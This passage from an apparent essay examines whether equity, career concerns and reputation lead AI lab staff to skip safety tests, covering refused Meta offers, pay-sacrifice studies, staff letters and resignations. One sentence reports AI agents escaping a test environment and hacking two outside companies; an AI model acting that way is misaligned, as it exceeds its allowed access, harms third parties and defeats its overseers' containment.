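Metz, another co-founder according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026), worked for Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Meta within a year. He returned to OpenAI during what Kahn and Goldman (2026) describe as a rush of key staff out of Thinking Machines (*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). He moved to Meta seven months later (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). It isn't known whether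 Meta made him an offer in 2025, so he may never have refused one.

Both mission and money could explain the refusals at Thinking Machines, though TechRepublic thought the main reason was probably mission. At a valuation of $12 billion, a co-founder with a hypothetical 3% stake would own $360 million of shares. If she expected the company to reach $50 billion without issuing new shares, she would expect her stake to be worth $1.5 billion, as much as the most that Meta reportedly offered Tulloch. That growth might have seemed a modest hope in 2025, when OpenAI's valuation had risen more than tenfold in two years.

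The same reasoning works less well for OpenAI staff. Ignoring dilution, an employee's equity worth $20 million at the $300 billion valuation of early 2025 would have been worth about $57 million at the $852 billion valuation of August 2026. If she had turned down $300 million from Meta, the prospect of that gain could hardly have been her only reason.

The people who turned Meta down may not have done so out of concern for safety, though. One OpenAI employee told Wired that the reported $300 million was "about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta". Others wondered whether they would have as much influence there. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* describes someone Meta approached who decided that a few hundred thousand dollars more wasn't worth giving up his work-life balance and a healthy workplace.

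These people would all count as having refused Meta's money, but only some of their reasons would make anyone more careful with a powerful model. Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of such care, because by staying silent he would have given up only the freedom to criticise.

### What people will give up for work they value

Economists have tried to measure such motives by how much pay people give up for work they prefer. Simply comparing people in different jobs can mislead, because a brilliant scientist may get both high pay and freedom to publish while a weaker one gets neither. This makes it look as if scientists give up no pay for that freedom.

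In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing postdocs, many of whom had several job offers. Employers that let researchers publish and follow their own interests offered the same biologist roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay. The discount appeared only when he compared each person's own offers.

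Publishing also builds a scientist's reputation, so some of these biologists may have accepted lower pay to improve their job prospects rather than to do something they loved. For *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Sauermann and Roach asked science and engineering PhD students how much more an employer would have to pay them to take a job that didn't let them publish, and the answers varied widely.

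Other researchers have looked at moral purpose more directly. For *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society and for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity. To switch, they wanted an average of about $24,000 more a year, with a median of $15,000. In *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work* (2017), Hu and Hirsh found that the lowest salary people would accept was about 32% lower for a job they found meaningful than for one they found meaningless.

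Respondents gave up no pay by answering this way. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu used real wages and found that Swedish workers earned roughly a tenth less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. Wage data are probably a better guide to what people do, but the sectors may also differ in other ways that affect pay.

When Ines plans to sell all her shares, the extra safety test costs her $14,400, or 2% of her holding. Even if she would give up only 10% of her pay to do work she believes in, she could easily accept a 2% loss to do that work properly. The comparison is less reassuring if she faces the same choice repeatedly. Ten tests that each cost her 2% would take about 18% of her holding, which is close to the discount Stern found.

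People may also accept a large sacrifice when they choose a job and then resist small ones later. Ines might feel that she has done her part because she took lower pay to work at a safety-minded lab.

The sums Meta reportedly offered are far larger than any in these studies. Marek's package is worth about $1.4 million a year, so a discount of a quarter would be $350,000. An offer from Meta of $75 million a year would be more than 50 times his present pay. Someone on his pay who refused it would be giving up 98% of what they could earn. They would have to care about their work far more than Stern's biologists did, or no longer care much about further millions.

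The second explanation would still be encouraging. A researcher who turned down $300 million for the sake of her colleagues is unlikely to skip a safety test for 2% of her shares. But if she stayed because she expected her own shares to be worth more than the offer, she has a strong reason to care about their price.

Attachment to a mission doesn't always make staff more cautious either. Those who fear a careless rival might both accept lower pay and oppose the test for the mission's sake.

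### Beliefs that come with the shares

People who already care about safety may choose to work at a lab that emphasises it. Once there, they receive shares worth millions, which may make it easier for even honest people to believe that their employer's next release is safe.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) shows how quickly a stake can change someone's reading of the evidence. In the experiment, pairs of participants tried to settle a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, one as the injured rider and the other as the driver. When they learned their roles before reading the case file, 28% of pairs failed to agree. When they learned them afterwards, 6% failed, though the evidence and the money at stake were the same.

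A researcher who studies AI risk at a university before joining a lab can assess the existing evidence before she has a financial stake in the lab, but new evidence keeps appearing after she joins, and she assesses it while owning shares.

Owning shares doesn't always make staff more optimistic. Kokotajlo came to expect advanced AI much sooner while his OpenAI units were vesting, and Ho thought his own shares were overvalued. But both of them left, and the people who remain may be the ones who found the evidence reassuring. If worried staff resign and confident staff stay, a lab's staff will look optimistic even if owning shares never changed anyone's mind. Optimists may also be more willing to hold on to shares, so finding that the richest employees worry least wouldn't show that wealth had made them complacent.

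A sudden rise in a company's valuation could help separate these explanations. Suppose a lab grants each new engineer $1 million of shares, and its valuation triples in May. An engineer who joined in April would then have shares worth $3 million, compared with $1 million for one who joined in June. The two groups should have arrived with similar views about AI. If the lab asked both groups every year how risky its next release was, and the April group became steadily less worried than the June group, the shares would be the most likely cause. Staff would have to answer anonymously, because otherwise those with the most unvested shares would have the most reason to sound confident.

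## Reputation beyond the current employer: staff letters and public resignations

If Ines skips a safety test, sells all her shares after the listing and joins another lab, an accident four years later won't reduce what she made from the shares. But it could still hurt her reputation and keep her from getting her next job, if employers find out she skipped the test. She could have thirty years of work ahead of her, so these career concerns might make her look further ahead than any vesting schedule would.

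Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that managers often behave well without a special pay scheme because they care what future employers will think of them. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modeled this idea mathematically and found that it was right only under narrow assumptions.

### How a reputation pays

In the model, a manager's results each year are the sum of her talent, her effort and luck, and employers see only the total. They pay her what they expect her to produce, so a good year raises their estimate of her talent and therefore her future pay. Employers expect her to work hard, so doing so doesn't make them overestimate her talent. But if she eased off, they would take her worse results as a sign of less talent.

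Suppose talent changes over time, so employers never finish learning about it. In the long run, an extra dollar of results this year adds *R* dollars to the present value of her future pay:

*R* = *dk* ÷ (1 − *d*(1 − *k*))

Here *d* is what a dollar of next year's pay is worth to her today, and *k* is the weight employers give to the latest results when they revise their estimate. If *d* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.5, *R* is about 82 cents, nearly as strong an incentive as owning the results. If luck blurs the results so much that *k* falls to 0.1, *R* is 47 cents. If *k* is 0.5 but she cares much less about next year, with *d* also at 0.5, *R* is only 33 cents. So reputation works best on people who are already patient, in jobs where good work shows quickly. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems*, fixed some errors in the paper's mathematics, which left its conclusions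 much the same.)

If a manager's talent never changes, the incentive fades as their record grows, because employers have little left to learn about someone with twenty years of results. At an AI company, career concerns may therefore be strongest among junior staff, who have the least say over releases.

A bigger problem for safety is that Ines's reputation improves when she launches a model on time but not when her extra tests prevent an accident, because employers can see only the launch.

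Career concerns can also discourage people from finding things out. Suppose Ines has designed a safeguard, and employers think there is a 50% chance she is talented. A talented designer's safeguard passes a strict test 90% of the time, and an untalented designer's 30%. On a vague test, the figures are 65% and 55%.

| Test | Chance that her safeguard passes | Chance she is talented, if it passes | Chance she is talented, if it fails |
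|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Vague | 60% | 54% | 44% |

With either test, employers' opinion of her stays at 50% on average. If her pay rises in line with that opinion, the strict test leaves her average pay unchanged but makes it much less certain. She may therefore prefer the vague test or no test, even though her company would learn far more from the strict one. In Holmstrom's own example, cautious managers prefer investments that could fail for reasons outside their control. Competition between labs may provide a similar excuse, since a manager whose rushed launch goes wrong can say that rivals left no choice.

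### Which audience matters

How staff earn a good reputation depends on who is judging them. Rival labs, which can pay the most, mainly see launches, benchmark scores and published research. Meta's recruiters in 2025, for example, had an obvious reason to want people who could build a better model quickly.

Academics judge researchers by their published work, and wanting to publish can bring a researcher into conflict with an employer. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI that October, had faced problems over research he wanted to publish. Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

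Organisations that fund AI safety work probably value independence more than the labs do, so a public objection may help someone who wants a grant from them. But they offer far fewer jobs and much less money. A critic can quickly become famous, even though the public can't easily tell whether the warning is right.

A researcher may not know which of these groups will matter to her in ten years. That could make her more careful, because a reputation for recklessness would rule her out of some jobs, while few employers would hold a sensible delay against her. But if she expects to spend her whole career at labs that are racing each other, the other groups' opinions will hardly matter to her.

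### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to ban or punish criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and to protect staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal activity, were not enough because many AI risks are not yet regulated.

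Current employees seem to have thought it risky to sign under their own names. All four who worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, though more than 700 of the company's staff had signed the letter seven months earlier demanding Altman's return. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to give his name. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former employees who gave their names, had already been ready to give up most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

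OpenAI had already released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, a much larger group signed a much milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. A copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

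Signing cannot have been very risky for most of them. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. An ambitious employee might have thought that signing would please company leaders.

That explanation doesn't account for the 267 people who signed anonymously, since nobody can build a reputation with an anonymous signature. They made up 24% of the total, whereas four of the five current employees who signed in 2024 did so anonymously. Some may have wanted privacy, but others presumably still saw a risk in giving their names.

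Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The rates could differ because staff at the three companies hold different beliefs, or because some felt safer signing than others. Little can be inferred from the estimates about those who didn't sign, many of whom may not have seen the letter in time.

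The signatories also disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a badly planned attempt to slow down could do more harm than good. Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher outside the labs, complained that the letter played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing signatures.

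The letter is some evidence against blaming everything on short horizons. If Ines's company alone spends three more months on testing, a rival may overtake it, but that risk goes away if every lab has to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A founder with $20 billion of shares and no plans to sell them could be unwilling for the same reason. But supporting a future slowdown is much easier than accepting one now, so the signatures don't show how the signatories would act when a delay threatened the price of their own shares.

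By August 4 more than 1,300 people had signed, and US congressman Josh Gottheimer had backed the letter (Office of Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026)). Altman also said that companies might have to pace AI development. But a week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident had shaken Altman, so he might have said this without the letter.

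### Leaving in public

Resigning is usually a more credible signal than signing a staff letter, because it requires a bigger sacrifice. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He moved to Anthropic, whose valuation has since risen much faster than OpenAI's, so leaving may have made him richer, though he could hardly have counted on that.

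Two more researchers left on the same day in February 2026. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote to colleagues that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other crises (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*). He also described pressure inside the company to push aside what really matters, according to Heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*. He made no specific demand and planned to devote himself to poetry.

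Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She worried that the company could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, though she didn't object to all advertising (The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*). Her warning in the New York Times was far more specific than Sharma's, but Gizmodo doubted that anyone was paying attention (*OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*).

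Sharma had been at Anthropic for two and a half years and Hitzig at OpenAI for two. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, he would have given up about three eighths of his original share grant and she half of hers.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about two months before his first shares would have vested. He may have kept equity from OpenAI, though, since he had spent a combined three years at the two companies. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

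His post had far more effect than the others. Senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). *AISN #81* reports that within days the chief executives of several labs had called for a slowdown and public attention to AI risk had surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The hacking incident and the July letter had made people more receptive to such a warning, so a similar post a year earlier might have had little effect.

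### Hired or shunned?

| Person | Public objection | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Criticised OpenAI on leaving, 2024 | Anthropic |
| William Saunders | Signed "Right to Warn" after leaving OpenAI | At Anthropic in July 2026 |
| Daniel Ziegler | Signed "Right to Warn" after leaving OpenAI | At Anthropic in July 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | Signed "Right to Warn" while at Google DeepMind | Still at Google in July 2026 |
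| Daniel Kokotajlo | Refused OpenAI's exit terms and signed "Right to Warn" | Runs a forecasting nonprofit |
| Zoë Hitzig | Criticised OpenAI on leaving, 2026 | Holds a fellowship at Harvard |
| Mrinank Sharma | Warned of global crises on leaving Anthropic, 2026 | Planned to turn to poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Criticised OpenAI and Anthropic on leaving, 2026 | Spoke at a protest outside Anthropic |

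The "Pacing the Frontier" list, which Saunders, Ziegler and Nanda all signed, gives their jobs in 2026. At least three of the seven people who signed the 2024 letter by name were therefore working at frontier labs two years later. That is encouraging for anyone who fears that one public objection will end a career in AI.

But these are mostly people with strong records, whom a lab might want despite their criticism. A junior engineer could find it much harder to get hired, and few outsiders would notice, because recruiters don't announce when they drop a candidate for signing a letter. Current employers can also respond sooner than prospective ones. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, at least two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Their signatures are unlikely to be the reason, since OpenAI had endorsed the letter and hundreds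 of their colleagues had signed it.

The effect of criticism on a person's job prospects also depends on which company they criticise. Anthropic presents itself as the more careful lab, so hiring OpenAI's critics fits its image and gets it experienced staff. Someone who leaves Anthropic because it is too reckless has no equally obvious place to go. As staff gather at the lab with the best reputation for safety, criticising that lab may come to harm a person's job prospects more than criticising any other.

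### Blame that many people share

Employers can easily identify staff who object publicly, but usually not those who quietly approve a risky release. Suppose launching on time would add $20,000 to Ines's future earnings, while an accident that employers blamed on her would reduce them by $1 million. Extra testing would delay the launch but remove a 5% chance of that accident. If employers were certain to trace the accident to her, the testing would save her $50,000 in expected earnings. That is more than the delay costs her, which is the $20,000 plus $14,400 in share value if she plans to sell all her shares.

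If ten people approved the release and employers divided the blame equally, the testing would protect only $5,000 of her earnings, and she would be $29,400 better off without the testing. The protected earnings would outweigh the other two amounts only if she expected to get at least about 69% of the blame.

At the departure rate implied by SignalFire's figures for OpenAI, more than half of the ten would have left by the time of the accident four years later. Their new employers might never learn who had argued for what. If other labs had skipped the same test, none of the ten would look unusually careless.

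A company could make responsibility easier to trace by keeping a sealed record of who approved each release and who objected. An outside evaluator would open it after a serious accident. Ines could then object without resigning, and future employers would eventually know she had been right. The record would do less for people whose extra tests prevented an accident, because nobody would have a reason to open it.
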